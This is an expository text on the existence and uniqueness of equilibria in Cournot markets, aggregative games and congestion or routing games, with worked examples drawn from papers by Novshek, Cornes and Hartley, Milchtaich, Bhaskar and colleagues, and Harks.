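A Cournot firm with output x earns xP(X) minus its production cost, where P(X) is the price when total output is X. Its profit is concave in x if its production cost is convex and 2P' + xP'' ≤ 0. With bounded outputs and continuous profits, Rosen's theorem then gives an equilibrium. Without concavity, a firm's best output can jump when its rivals change theirs, and there may be no combination of outputs in which every firm's output is its best response to the others. *On the Foundations of the Theory of Monopolistic Competition* (Roberts and Sonnenschein, 1977) gives simple examples of markets that have no equilibrium for this reason.

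A market with two firms shows the mechanism. The price is 90 − X, but an exporter buys any quantity at 25, so the price never falls below that. A large firm can produce up to 80 at no cost, and a small firm produces at a cost of 30 per unit.

If the small firm stays out, the large firm earns the most by selling 45 at a price of 45. This earns it 2025, slightly more than the 2000 from selling 80 at 25. But at a price of 45, the small firm enters and produces 7.5. The large firm could now earn at most about 1702 by restricting its output, so it sells 80 at 25 instead. The small firm cannot cover its costs at this price, so it leaves, and the large firm returns to a price of 45.

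The only outputs that could stop the cycle are 40 for the large firm and 10 for the small one, where neither gains from a small change. But the large firm earns 1600 there and would still rather sell 80 at a price of 25, so the market has no pure equilibrium. If the large firm's capacity belonged to a continuum of firms, there would be an equilibrium in which they all produce at full capacity, the price is 25, and the small firm stays out.

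Novshek (1985), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, found a condition on demand that prevents such cycles. The price P must fall smoothly to zero as total output X rises, with P' + XP'' ≤ 0 along the way. This means that a firm's marginal revenue never rises when its rivals produce more. The exporter's case violates this condition because the small firm brings the price closer to 25 when it produces more, and at 25 the large firm can expand without lowering the price further.

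Under Novshek's condition, production costs need not be convex. They must not decrease with output, but they may jump up when a firm starts to produce. With two firms, an equilibrium exists because each firm's best output falls, possibly with jumps, as the other's rises. Applying one firm's reaction and then the other's therefore gives a combined response that rises with the starting output. A rising function from an interval to itself always has a fixed point, even if it jumps, and here a fixed point gives an equilibrium.

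The market example with a set-up cost meets Novshek's condition, so it has an equilibrium with atomic firms too. With ten equal firms, eight supply about 47.4 each and two stay idle, and the price is about 52.1. An idle firm that entered would earn at most 1131 per unit of weight before the set-up cost of 1250, so it stays out. If nine firms were active, each would earn only 1215 and would not cover the set-up cost.

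### Players who cannot split their weight

An unsplittable player's actions do not form a convex set, so Rosen's theorem does not apply. Rosenthal (1973), in *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, showed that a congestion game still has a pure equilibrium when all players have equal weight, for any network and any journey times.

The proof uses a potential, which is the sum over all roads of c(1) + c(2) + … + c(k), where k is the number of users on the road. This is the counterpart of the Beckmann potential for indivisible players. A player who leaves a road with k users removes the term c(k), the time that the player spent there. A player who joins a road with k users adds c(k + 1), the time that the player will now spend. Every improving switch therefore lowers the potential by the time that the player saves. There are only finitely many profiles, so the switching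 must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

Equal weights alone do not guarantee an equilibrium, as the matcher example shows. Rosenthal's argument also requires that a given number of users on a road cause the same delay for everyone.

With unequal weights, the total of the players' recorded costs is still a potential if journey times are affine. Exponential journey times also have a potential. If the delay on a road with load X is e^X, the potential is the sum of e^X over all roads. When a player of weight w joins a road and brings its load to X, the sum rises by e^X − e^(X−w), which is 1 − e^(−w) times the player's delay. For a given player, that factor is the same on every road, so every improving switch lowers the sum. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, note that potentials for unequal weights exist only for linear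 and exponential costs.

An equilibrium may not exist when some journey times are quadratic in the load. In *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) constructed a family of games with no equilibrium, one of which has just two companies. The north has a road and a bridge, and so does the south. The journey time on each road equals its load, and on each bridge it is 0.45 times the square of the load. A heavy company, of weight 1, must use the road and the bridge on the same side. A light company, of weight 1/2, must use the road on one side and the bridge on the other.

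The companies always meet exactly once, on a road or on a bridge. Their journey times depend only on where they meet:

| Meeting place | Heavy company | Light company | Which company gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road | 1.5 + 0.45 = 1.95 | 1.5 + 0.1125 = 1.6125 | Light |
| A bridge | 1 + 1.0125 = 2.0125 | 0.5 + 1.0125 = 1.5125 | Heavy |

The heavy company prefers to meet on a road and the light company on a bridge, and either can change the meeting place by switching routes. As in matching pennies, one of them always wants to move, so the game has no pure equilibrium. They prefer different meeting places because their weights differ. If both had weight 1, their journey times would be equal wherever they met, so they would prefer the same meeting place and stay there.

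With quadratic costs, an equilibrium always exists when each route is a single road. If delays rise strictly with load, a player who switches to save time shortens the delay on the old road. The new road, even with that player on it, has a shorter delay than the old road had before the switch. Each switch therefore lowers the list of all road delays, sorted from longest to shortest, in dictionary order. The switching must eventually stop, and it stops at an equilibrium because no player can save time by switching again.

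*Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) describes a wider class of games that always have an equilibrium, in which each player's available sets of resources are the bases of a matroid. A player in such a game can get from any available set to any other by exchanging one resource at a time. The two companies above cannot do this, because each has to change its road and its bridge together.

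### How badly existence can fail

Switching saves little in the two-company game. The heavy company cuts its journey time by about 3 per cent and the light company by about 6 per cent. Computer scientists usually measure how far a profile is from equilibrium by a ratio rather than by the fixed amount ε. For example, a profile is an equilibrium within a factor of 2 if no player can cut their cost by more than half.

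Christodoulou and colleagues report that games with polynomial costs of degree d always have an equilibrium within a factor of d, which is 2 for quadratic costs. They also show that some quadratic games have no equilibrium within any factor below about 1.054. This lower bound rises to 1.107 for cubic costs and 1.153 for degree four, and it grows without limit as the degree rises, at least in proportion to √d/ln d. The true threshold lies between the upper and lower bounds.

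The number of players also limits how far a game can be from having an equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that if costs do not decrease with load, a game with n players has an approximate equilibrium within a factor of n. A game between two companies therefore always has one within a factor of 2, and a large factor can be needed only when there are many players.

Deciding whether a particular game has an equilibrium is also hard. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for polynomial costs of any fixed degree of at least two, meaning that a proposed equilibrium is easy to check but no efficient method is known for deciding whether one exists. Their proof builds a congestion game from a logic circuit and attaches a small game that has no equilibrium. The combined game has an equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output "true". The problem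 is just as hard for approximate equilibria, up to the approximation factors at which their example games have no equilibrium.

Even when an equilibrium exists, finding it can take a very long time. Some congestion games, including ones with equal weights, have starting points from which every sequence of improving switches is exponentially long. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore developed an efficient algorithm for finding approximate equilibria when costs are polynomials of any fixed degree. For linear costs and unequal weights, it reaches a profile in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of about 2.62.

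## How many equilibria are there when the aggregate is a single number?

A game may have several equilibria, in which case the model does not predict which one the players will reach. When the aggregate is a single number, such as total output, we can find all the equilibria by solving one equation in that number.

### From many players to one equation

The usual way to find an equilibrium is to work out how each player responds to all the others, which gives as many equations as there are players. Selten started from the total X instead. For a given X, he asked what player i could be contributing if X were an equilibrium total. That contribution must be a best response to what the others supply, which is X minus the contribution itself. According to *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013), Selten called this contribution, as a function of X, the *Einpassungsfunktion*,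 roughly the "fitting-in function". *The Geometry of Aggregative Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2005) calls it the replacement function, because a player whose contribution was removed from X would put exactly that amount back.

In the supply example, firm i's contribution is w_i x_i, and its best choice satisfies x_i = (90 − X)/(1 + w_i). Its replacement function is therefore w_i(90 − X)/(1 + w_i). Dividing by X gives the firm's share of the total:

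s_i(X) = w_i(90 − X) / ((1 + w_i)X).

A total X is an equilibrium total exactly when these shares sum to one, because only then do the contributions that fit X add up to X.

With two equal firms, each firm's share of the total X is (90 − X)/(3X). At a total of 30, each firm would want to supply two-thirds of it, so the shares sum to 4/3 and the total is too low. At 45, each would want to supply one-third, so the shares sum to 2/3 and the total is too high. At 36, each share is one half and each firm supplies 18, as in the earlier table. The shares fall steadily as X rises, so 36 is the only total at which they sum to one. Any other mix of weights also has only one such total, since the sum of the shares is always a constant times (90 − X)/X.

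A player's share function starts at the total the player would supply alone, where the share is one. For a firm of weight 1/2, that total is 22.5, and no equilibrium total can be lower. The function reaches zero at 90, where the price is zero and the firm supplies nothing.

Dividing by X matters in markets where replacement functions do not always fall. Suppose that buyers always spend 1 in total, so the price is 1/X, and that a firm produces at a constant cost of c per unit. Its marginal revenue from output y is 1/X − y/X². Setting this equal to c gives the replacement function y = X − cX², which rises until X = 1/(2c) and then falls. The share, 1 − cX, falls throughout, so the shares of two firms with the same cost sum to one only at X = 1/(2c).

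Contests have this form too. If players spend money to compete for a prize, and each player's chance of winning is that player's share of total spending, the prize takes the place of the buyers' budget. Payoffs then jump at zero, because any spending, however small, wins the whole prize when nobody else spends. A single firm in the market above has no best output for the same reason. Its revenue is 1 however little it sells, so it always prefers to sell less. Von Mouche and Szidarovszky (2024), in *Aggregative games with discontinuous payoffs at the origin*, use the method to prove uniqueness for games that allow such jumps.

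### Three conditions for a single equilibrium

Cornes and Hartley prove that a game has exactly one equilibrium with a positive total if every player meets three conditions. (If no player has a best output when alone, as in the contest, the shares must also sum to more than one when X is close to zero.)

The aggregate crossing condition requires that at most one contribution by the player fits any given total X. The player's share is then a function of X, and the total determines what everyone does. Cornes and Hartley give an example in which the condition fails. Two firms can each produce up to 1 at a cost of 1/3 per unit. The price is 2 − X until X reaches 1, after which it falls twice as fast, as 3 − 2X. When X = 1, each unit earns a margin of 2/3. If a firm producing y expands slightly, it gains 2/3 per extra unit but loses 2y because the price falls on its existing sales, so it does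 not expand if y is above 1/3. If it cuts back slightly, it loses 2/3 per unit cut and gains only y from the higher price, so it does not cut back if y is below 2/3. Every division of the total in which both firms produce between 1/3 and 2/3 is therefore an equilibrium, which gives infinitely many equilibria, all with the same total.

The radial crossing condition requires that a player's share of the total takes any given value at no more than one total. ("Radial" refers to a graph of contribution against total, where a constant share is a ray from the origin.) Since a share must eventually shrink towards zero as the total X grows, the condition holds only if the share falls throughout. Cornes and Hartley's version of a search game by the economist Peter Diamond shows what this rules out. Suppose two people look for trading partners. Each chooses an effort x between 0 and 2, the benefit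 is the product of the two efforts, and the cost is x²/2. Each person does best by matching the other, so each share is one half at every total, and any pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium. If the cost is x³/3 instead, the shares fall as the total rises, and the only equilibrium with positive effort is for both to choose 1. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because searching is pointless if nobody else searches. Cornes and Hartley find that, in general, there is at most one equilibrium with positive effort if marginal cost rises more than in proportion to effort.

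The remaining condition is that the player's best responses to any given output of the others form a convex set. Together with the two crossing conditions, it gives the player a single best response that never jumps as the others' output changes. Without this condition, some totals may have no contribution from the player that is consistent with them, and the sum of the shares can jump from above one to below one without equaling one, which is how a Cournot market can fail to have an equilibrium.

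For smooth payoffs, derivatives are easier to check. Let g(y, X) be the player's marginal payoff from a contribution y, including the own-effect term. Cornes and Hartley show that all three conditions hold if, wherever g is zero,

∂g/∂y < 0 and y ∂g/∂y + X ∂g/∂X < 0.

The first inequality gives the aggregate crossing condition, and the second gives the radial crossing condition. *On Cournot Oligopolies with a Biconcave Price Function* (von Mouche, 2025) builds on a recent uniqueness theorem centred on the same two inequalities. Older work required ∂g/∂y and ∂g/∂X both to be negative everywhere. That requirement excludes the market with price 1/X, because ∂g/∂X is positive there for any firm with more than half the sales.

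Cornes and Hartley also show that their conditions are almost the weakest possible among those that apply to each player separately. One player's share function may have flat or vertical stretches, but if it departs from the conditions any further, the game with some well-behaved opponent has either several equilibria or none. A particular game can still have a single equilibrium when one player's share rises, if the other shares fall fast enough to compensate.

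### Where weight makes uniqueness harder

The calculation is simpler for a continuum of players. As in the existence proof, let R(X) be the total when every player chooses a best action given X, so that R(X) = X in equilibrium. If R does not rise with X, there is at most one equilibrium, because if there were two, R would be larger at the one with the larger total. Some players may still do more when the total rises, as long as others cut back enough to offset them.

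In a market of firms with weight zero, total output X is unique if the price falls with output and costs are convex, because no firm then supplies more when X is higher. The kink in Cornes and Hartley's example would not matter to such firms. With the same costs and total capacity as the firms in that example, they would together produce 4/3, where the price equals the unit cost of 1/3. This total would be unique, but any of the firms could produce it, since all of them would be indifferent.

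A firm with weight also responds to the slope of the price function, and the slope can change with X in awkward ways. Consider a firm with a fixed share σ of total output. Its marginal profit is P(X) + σXP'(X) − c'(σX), where P is the price and c the firm's cost. The radial condition holds if this falls as X rises, which requires

(1 + σ)P' + σXP'' − σc'' < 0.

When σ is close to zero, only P' remains, and the condition is that P is decreasing. As σ grows, the curvature of the price function matters more. If demand flattens quickly enough, P'' is large and the inequality can fail for a large firm even though it holds for a small one.

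The earlier market with an exporter, where the price is 90 − X but never less than 25, has two equilibria when two equal firms can each produce up to 35 at no cost. In the first, both produce 30, the price is 30 and each earns 900. Neither gains by selling all 35 units, because the price would drop to 25 and the firm would earn 875. In the second, both produce 35 and each earns 875. A firm that restricted its output to raise the price could earn at most about 756. Total output is 60 in the first equilibrium and 70 in the second, and each firm's share is one half in both.

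If the same capacity of 70 belonged to a continuum of firms, they would all produce as much as they could at any positive price, and 70 would be the only equilibrium total. Just three equal firms would give the same result. Each could produce at most 23.3, so it would gain more from selling another unit than it would lose from the lower price on its other sales.

Cornes and Hartley have a general result of this sort for firms that come in identical groups. If every group has at least n members and costs are convex, no firm can have a share above 1/n in equilibrium, so only shares up to 1/n matter. The inequality then becomes

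(n + 1)P' + XP'' < 0.

When n = 1, the condition is that total revenue is concave in output. As n increases, the first term dominates, and for most ordinary demand functions the condition eventually requires only that price fall as output rises. For example, if the elasticity of demand is constant, the condition holds when that elasticity is greater than 1/n.

### When a player enters or a cost changes

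Adding a player raises the equilibrium total if all shares fall with X and the newcomer is active. The newcomer adds a share at every total below its dropout value, so the shares now sum to more than one at the old equilibrium, and X must rise to bring the sum back to one. Cornes and Hartley prove this for any number of players who meet their conditions.

Suppose a third firm of weight 1/2 joins the two in the supply example. Each firm then has a share of (90 − X)/(3X), and the shares sum to one at X = 45. Total supply rises from 36 to 45, while the original firms each cut their supply from 18 to 15 and their payoff per unit of weight falls from 1296 to 900. A continuum of total weight 1 also supplies 45, but the third firm adds capacity, raising the total weight to 3/2. If more such firms keep entering, total supply approaches 90, where the price is zero.

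Whether entry hurts the existing players depends on how the aggregate affects them. In a market, entry hurts existing firms because a higher total lowers the price. With a public good, a new contributor raises the total and makes the existing contributors better off, even though they usually give less than before.

A player's output need not fall when someone enters. Suppose the price is 1/X and two firms have unit costs of 1 and 3. Total output is 0.25, of which the low-cost firm produces 0.1875. When another firm with a unit cost of 3 enters, total output rises to about 0.286 and the low-cost firm's output rises to about 0.204. Its share falls from 75 per cent to about 71 per cent, and its profit falls from about 0.56 to 0.51. The share functions therefore determine whether total output and each firm's profit rise or fall, but not whether each firm's output does.

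Acemoglu and Jensen do not require the equilibrium to be unique. Their results describe changes in the smallest and largest equilibrium totals, or in a player's smallest and largest equilibrium actions. They work with two alternative assumptions.

One assumption is strategic substitutes, which means that each player's best action falls or stays the same when the others do more. Entry then reduces the combined contribution of the existing players, as does an outside addition to the aggregate. If a public producer adds 10 units in the supply example, two equal firms cut their combined output from 36 to 32, so total supply rises by 6. A continuum of firms cuts its output from 45 to 40, so total supply rises by 5. Under the same assumption, a change that makes one player's action more profitable at the margin raises that player's smallest and largest equilibrium actions and reduces what the others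 contribute in those equilibria.

The restriction to smallest and largest actions is necessary. Suppose the price is 90 − X and two firms can each produce up to 30. Each firm's marginal cost, 60 − 1.5y, falls quickly as its output y rises. There are three equilibria: both firms produce 20, or either one produces 30 and the other nothing. If the first firm's marginal cost falls by 3 at every output, its output in the middle equilibrium falls from 20 to 18 and its rival's rises to 24. The first firm's smallest equilibrium output rises from 0 to 6 and its largest stays at 30, consistent with Acemoglu and Jensen's theorem.

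The other assumption, local solvability, rules out this reversal directly. For players who choose a single number, a slightly stronger version of it is Cornes and Hartley's first derivative test, which requires ∂g/∂y < 0 wherever g is zero. Lower costs raise g. If g falls with the player's own contribution, the player must contribute more to bring g back to zero at the same total, so the replacement function moves up. In the example with falling marginal costs, g rises with the firm's own output, so the replacement function moves down. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that, under local solvability and standard smoothness and concavity assumptions, entry or a change that raises marginal payoffs increases the smallest and largest equilibrium totals. The result does not require strategic substitutes, so it covers many contests. Adding the second derivative test makes the equilibrium total unique.

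### Which conclusions need negligible players

If a single player of weight zero becomes more efficient, X does not change, so the player faces the same price and does not produce less, whatever the shape of its costs. For a firm with positive weight, the conclusion that it does not produce less depends on assumptions like the two above, because its rivals react to its new output and it reacts to them.

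When many negligible players change at once, X does move, and the effect depends only on how R changes. Acemoglu and Jensen (2010), in *Robust comparative statics in large static games*, analyse games of this kind, in which everyone takes the aggregate as given. If a change raises what players want to do at each value of X, the graph of R shifts up, and its first and last crossings with the line R = X move to the right. Camacho, Kamihigashi and Sağlam (2018) extend the result to policies, such as a redistribution of income, that lead some people to do more and others less. The smallest and largest equilibrium totals still rise if the overall response is positive.

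The argument also holds when atomic players react in opposite directions, provided that their shares fall with X and that one adds up the changes in their replacement functions. Adding up what they would do if they took X as fixed can mislead, because it leaves out their own effect on the total. In the supply example, firms that ignored this effect would supply 90 − X per unit of weight. Moving capacity from one firm to another would then leave the total unchanged, which is correct for a continuum. But for two firms that begin with half the capacity each, changing the split to 90 and 10 per cent lowers total supply from 36 to about 32.5.

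Acemoglu and Jensen note that their results for a continuum of players also describe changes in the ε-Nash (approximate) equilibria of games with a large, finite number of players, each of whom takes account of their small effect on the aggregate.

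## Is the equilibrium unique when players spread their weight over several resources?

When a game has a single aggregate, share functions let us find its equilibria by solving one equation. But a road network has a separate total for every road, and the load a company wants to put on one road depends on its loads on the others. Game theorists usually prove that such a game has only one equilibrium by assuming there are two and deriving a contradiction.

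### Independent drivers

Suppose that every driver has weight zero, and that journey times are the same for all drivers and rise strictly with load. Let X_a be the load on road a in one equilibrium and Y_a its load in another. The variational inequality for the first equilibrium gives

Σ c_a(X_a)(Y_a − X_a) ≥ 0.

Exchanging the two equilibria gives Σ c_a(Y_a)(X_a − Y_a) ≥ 0, and the sum of the two inequalities is

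Σ (c_a(X_a) − c_a(Y_a))(X_a − Y_a) ≤ 0.

Because c_a is strictly increasing, each product is positive wherever X_a and Y_a differ. They therefore cannot differ on any road.

This argument shows that the loads are unique, but the drivers' routes need not be. Two drivers who make the same trip can swap routes without changing any load. Even the number of drivers on each route can vary. Suppose two identical roads lead to a bridge and two more lead away from it. Each road carries half the traffic, but the drivers who arrive on the left may all leave on the left, all leave on the right, or split between the two.

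*Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* (Milchtaich, 2005) shows that loads are still unique if drivers' costs differ by fixed amounts, for instance because some drivers dislike tunnels. These amounts cancel when the two inequalities are combined. But uniqueness can fail if drivers differ in how much congestion adds to their costs.

Scaled to a total weight of 7, one of Milchtaich's examples has a town with two entry roads, A and B, and two exit roads, C and D. Drivers can cross the town or take a bypass, which costs each of them six times its load. There are three groups:

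| Group | Weight | Cost of crossing the town |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 + 3X_A + 3X_C |
| Second | 2 | 8X_A + X_D |
| Third | 2 | X_B + 8X_C |

In one equilibrium, the first group takes the bypass and the others cross the town. Everyone's cost is 18, and nobody could lower it by switching routes. In another equilibrium, the first group crosses the town, the others take the bypass, and everyone's cost is 24. The second and third groups are very sensitive to traffic on the roads they share with the first group, so they stay out of the town when that group is there. Together they crowd the bypass enough to keep the first group in the town. If the first group's fixed cost is slightly below 6, the first equilibrium disappears, and every driver's cost is above 18.

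The routes in this example overlap. If each driver instead chooses one of several parallel roads, loads are unique however much the drivers' costs differ, as Milchtaich had already proved for large crowding games. Suppose two equilibria have different loads, and call a road busy if it carries more traffic in the first than in the second. A driver on a busy road in the first equilibrium has a lower cost in the second, because that road is emptier there. Any driver whose cost is lower in the second equilibrium must be on a busy road there, since any other road would have been at least as good in the first. So everyone who uses a busy road in the first equilibrium also uses one in the second. The busy roads together therefore carry at least as much traffic in the second equilibrium as in the first, which contradicts their definition.

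Crowding games with finitely many players often have several equilibria. If there are as many players as actions and crowding is costly enough, every assignment of one player to each action is an equilibrium, because a player who moved would have to share an action. With ten players, there are 3,628,800 such equilibria. In Milchtaich's m-replicas, the equilibria almost always converge to the single equilibrium of the continuum as the copies become smaller.

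Even with a continuum of drivers, unique loads do not determine which drivers use which road. If two groups are both indifferent between the same two roads, some members of one can swap roads with some members of the other. Milchtaich proved that such cases are exceptional, so a large crowding game generically has just one equilibrium. If there are finitely many groups, the number that split among several actions is then smaller than the number of actions. In an application to ecology, the groups are animal species and the actions are habitats, so the number of generalists, species that use several habitats, should be smaller than the number of habitats.

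### Companies on parallel roads

At equilibrium, a company that can split its load has the same marginal cost, c(X) + x_i c'(X), on every road it uses. We call this common value the company's level. The company's marginal cost on any other road is at least this level.

According to *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users* (Richman and Shimkin, 2007), Orda, Rom and Shimkin proved in 1993 that the equilibrium on parallel roads is unique if each company's marginal cost rises with both its own load and the total load. This condition holds when journey times are strictly increasing and convex. Companies may differ in size and in their cost functions.

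The proof resembles the one for crowding games. Suppose there are two equilibria, and let S be the set of roads with more total load in the second. A company whose level is no higher in the second equilibrium has no more of its own load than before on any road in S, because the extra traffic there has raised its marginal cost. A company whose level is higher has at least as much load as before on every road outside S, and therefore no more than before on S, because its total load is fixed. Since no company has increased its load on S, the total load there cannot have risen, so S must be empty and the total load on each road is the same in both equilibria. Each company's own loads are then the same too, because its marginal cost would otherwise have to rise on one road it uses and fall on another.

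This argument relies on a company being able to move load from any road to any other. In a network, a company that leaves one road may have to use two others instead.

### Two equilibria with the same roads and the same companies

For years it was unclear whether splittable players could have several equilibria when everyone on a road faces the same delay. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues found the first examples in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*. In one example, just two companies ship from the same origin to the same destination. They can use a direct road and two outer routes, each with one stop on the way. A road connecting the stops also allows a zigzag route, which uses the more congestible half of each outer route.

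| Route | Large company, first equilibrium | Large company, second equilibrium | Small company, first equilibrium | Small company, second equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 425.4 | 417.4 | 185.4 | 190.4 |
| Each outer route | 500 | 504 | 0 | 0 |
| Zigzag | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 |

Delays hardly differ between the two equilibria. On the direct road, for example, the delay is 934.6 in the first and 932.2 in the second. The slopes of the delay functions differ much more, because each of the three congestible roads has a kink between its two equilibrium loads. From the first equilibrium to the second, the slope on the direct road falls from 1 to 0.57, and the slopes on the other two both fall from 0.55 to 0.17. The large company's marginal cost on all its routes is 1360 in the first equilibrium and 1170 in the second.

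Independent drivers would respond only to the delays, so their loads on these roads would be unique. A company's own-effect term also depends on the slope, so a change in slope can make a different division of its traffic optimal. The kinks are convenient but not necessary. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that only each road's delay and slope at the two equilibrium loads matter, so a smooth convex curve with the same values would also work.

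### Which networks guarantee a single equilibrium?

Milchtaich's 2005 paper identifies the networks on which loads are unique for drivers of weight zero, whatever increasing cost functions the drivers have. A network has this property exactly when it is nearly parallel or consists of several nearly parallel networks joined end to end. A nearly parallel network has either one route, or two separate routes plus any number of parallel paths that all join the same two points. The town with a bypass is not nearly parallel. It is one of four small networks, and every network without the uniqueness property has at least one of these four embedded in it.

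Richman and Shimkin found that the same networks guarantee uniqueness for companies, provided that each company's marginal cost rises with its own load and the total load. One reason for the match is that their model can represent a group of independent drivers as a single company whose cost on each road is the area under the journey-time curve from the other users' load up to the total load. The company's marginal cost is then the journey time, so it behaves as the drivers would.

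Both of these results allow players to have different costs. Bhaskar and colleagues studied the case where everyone on a road has the same delay and the delay functions are increasing and convex. With two companies, many more networks then guarantee a single equilibrium. The network need only avoid the pattern in the two-company example, where four points are all connected to one another. (Formally, the network must not contain this pattern as a minor, meaning that deleting and merging roads cannot produce it.) The two companies may have different origins and destinations, and even different delay functions.

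With three or more types of company, where a type is a combination of size, origin and destination, assuming common delays does not help guarantee a unique equilibrium. The equilibrium is again guaranteed to be unique only on nearly parallel networks, in a slightly more general form that allows different origins and destinations. The counterexample to uniqueness on other networks uses the same network as the example of the town with a bypass and has 200 companies, of which 198 are identical.

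Bhaskar and colleagues prove that any number of companies have a unique equilibrium if they come in two sizes, share an origin and a destination, and travel on a series-parallel network. Such a network can be built from a single road by repeatedly replacing a road with two parallel roads or two successive ones. The series-parallel condition is sufficient but not necessary. A network with two outer routes, one road connecting them, and no direct road is not series-parallel, but it is nearly parallel, so the paper's own theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium for companies of any sizes. The paper's introduction nevertheless presents the two-size result as an "if and only if", and Harks and Timmermans (2018) repeat this in *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*.

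| Players | Costs on each road | Networks that guarantee unique loads |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers of weight zero | The same for everyone | All |
| Drivers of weight zero | Different | Nearly parallel |
| Two companies | The same or different | Those without four mutually connected points |
| Companies of two sizes, one origin and destination | The same | At least all series-parallel and all nearly parallel ones |
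| Companies of three or more types | The same or different | Nearly parallel |

In all these results, traffic in one direction does not slow traffic in the other. Harks and Timmermans also consider undirected networks, where both directions share capacity, as on a single-track railway. With at least three players, any loop of three or more lines then allows several equilibria for some choice of origins and destinations.

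### How sharply may delays rise?

A guarantee can also come from the cost functions instead of the network. Bhaskar and colleagues' example needs delays that suddenly become much steeper, and earlier work had shown that polynomials up to degree three are safe. In July 2026, Harks found the exact limit for games in which a company's possible loads form any closed, bounded and convex set. With n players, the equilibrium is always unique if every cost function satisfies

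X c''(X) ≤ γ_n c'(X), where γ_n = 2 + 4/(n − 1),

and if c(X) + X c'(X), the marginal cost of a player who is alone on the resource, is strictly increasing. The usual assumption that X c(X) is convex applies throughout. If a class of cost functions contains one that breaks either condition, some game with costs from that class has several equilibria. For this converse, the class must be closed under rescaling a cost function and adding a constant to it.

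For c(X) = X^d, the ratio X c''/c' is d − 1, so the condition is d ≤ γ_n + 1.

| Players | γ_n | Highest whole-number power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 or more | Between 2 and 3 | 3 |

Bhaskar and colleagues cite an earlier result that the equilibrium is unique when all delays are multiples of the same power of the load, however high that power is. Harks's counterexamples to uniqueness add a fixed delay to the power, so this result does not cover them.

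The condition is harder to meet for queues, because their delay becomes infinite as the load approaches capacity. In a standard model the delay is 1/(k − X), where k is the capacity and X is the load, and the ratio X c''/c' is 2X/(k − X). The condition therefore holds up to three-quarters of capacity with two companies, but only up to half with a very large number of companies. Richman and Shimkin had noted that an older general condition for uniqueness also fails for such queues under heavy congestion.

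Harks's proof starts like the one for independent drivers, but with marginal costs in place of journey times. If there are two equilibria, one moves gradually from the first to the second and tracks how the marginal costs change. The equilibrium conditions imply that these changes, each multiplied by the corresponding change in load, cannot have a positive sum. Suppose that player i's load on a resource changes at the rate u_i. The resource's contribution to the sum is then

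c'(X)[Σu_i² + (Σu_i)²] + c''(X)(Σx_i u_i)(Σu_i).

The first part is never negative. With convex costs, the second part is negative if players with large loads cut back while the total rises. The worst case is one in which a single player has the whole load X and reduces it at rate 1, while each of the other n − 1 players adds 2/(n − 1). The total then rises at rate 1, and the expression becomes

γ_n c'(X) − X c''(X).

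If this is never negative, no other combination of loads and changes gives a negative value either. Because the lone player's marginal cost is required to be strictly increasing, the sum is then positive for any two different profiles, so there cannot be two equilibria. Without that requirement, a player who is alone on a resource could be indifferent between a range of loads.

A simplified version of Harks's construction shows what happens beyond the limit. Single-track lines connect three towns in a triangle, and each of three companies ships a load of 1 between a different pair of towns. A company can use the direct line or detour over the other two. The delay on each line is 5.1 + X⁶, where X is the total load on that line in both directions.

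If all three companies use only their direct lines, every line has a load of 1. The marginal cost of direct traffic is 6.1 + 6 = 12.1, and that of the detour is 2 × 6.1 = 12.2, so no company gains by switching. In a second equilibrium, each company sends about 8.3 per cent of its traffic by the detour. The load on every line is then 1.083, and both options have a marginal cost of about 14.9. Each company's total delay is 19 per cent higher than in the first equilibrium. Independent shippers would have only one equilibrium here, because two equally busy lines always take longer than one.

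Suppose that all three companies divert the same share θ. The marginal cost of the detour minus that of the direct line is

c(1 + θ) − (1 − 3θ)c'(1 + θ).

This difference is 0.1 when θ is zero, and its slope there is 4c'(1) − c''(1), where 4 is γ_3. For X⁶ the slope is 24 − 30 = −6, so the detour becomes relatively more attractive as the companies start to use it. The difference falls to zero at a share of about 2 per cent, which gives a third equilibrium, and returns to zero at 8.3 per cent. With a fifth power, the slope would be 20 − 20 = 0, exactly at the limit.

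For n players, Harks builds an equilibrium at which a joint change by all players reinforces itself in this way. By a topological theorem, each isolated equilibrium has a positive or negative count, and these counts add up to one if there are finitely many equilibria. Harks's equilibrium has a count of minus one, so at least one other must exist. Harks also gives examples on networks of one-way roads without loops, so the result does not depend on single-track lines.

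The same curvature limit determines whether companies that adjust gradually always approach equilibrium. In Harks's model, each company finds the plan that would have the lowest cost if its current marginal costs stayed fixed, and moves some way towards it. A small penalty discourages it from concentrating its load. Within the limit, the companies always approach an equilibrium of this process, but beyond it there are games in which they move away from one even if they start very close to it. On parallel roads, every equilibrium in which all companies use all roads is locally stable, whatever the curvature.

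### Why do more players make the condition stricter?

As the number of players n grows, γ_n falls towards 2, so Harks's condition becomes harder to meet. Yet in a continuum of players with common costs, strictly increasing costs are enough for uniqueness. These results are consistent because having more players doesn't necessarily mean having smaller ones.

In the worst case for the condition, one player has the entire load on a resource, however many others there are. Extra players matter because they can divide the increase among themselves, which reduces the sum of the u_i² that helps keep the expression positive. The condition must cover this case because it depends only on the cost functions and the number of players.

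If all n players have equal loads on a resource, x_i = X/n, the second part of the expression becomes

c''(X)(X/n)(Σu_i)².

This is never negative when costs are convex, and it shrinks as n grows. The danger therefore comes from unequal loads.

A limit on each player's share of the load gives a weaker requirement. Suppose that no player has more than a share σ of the load on any resource. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expression is then positive if

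√σ X c''(X) < 2c'(X).

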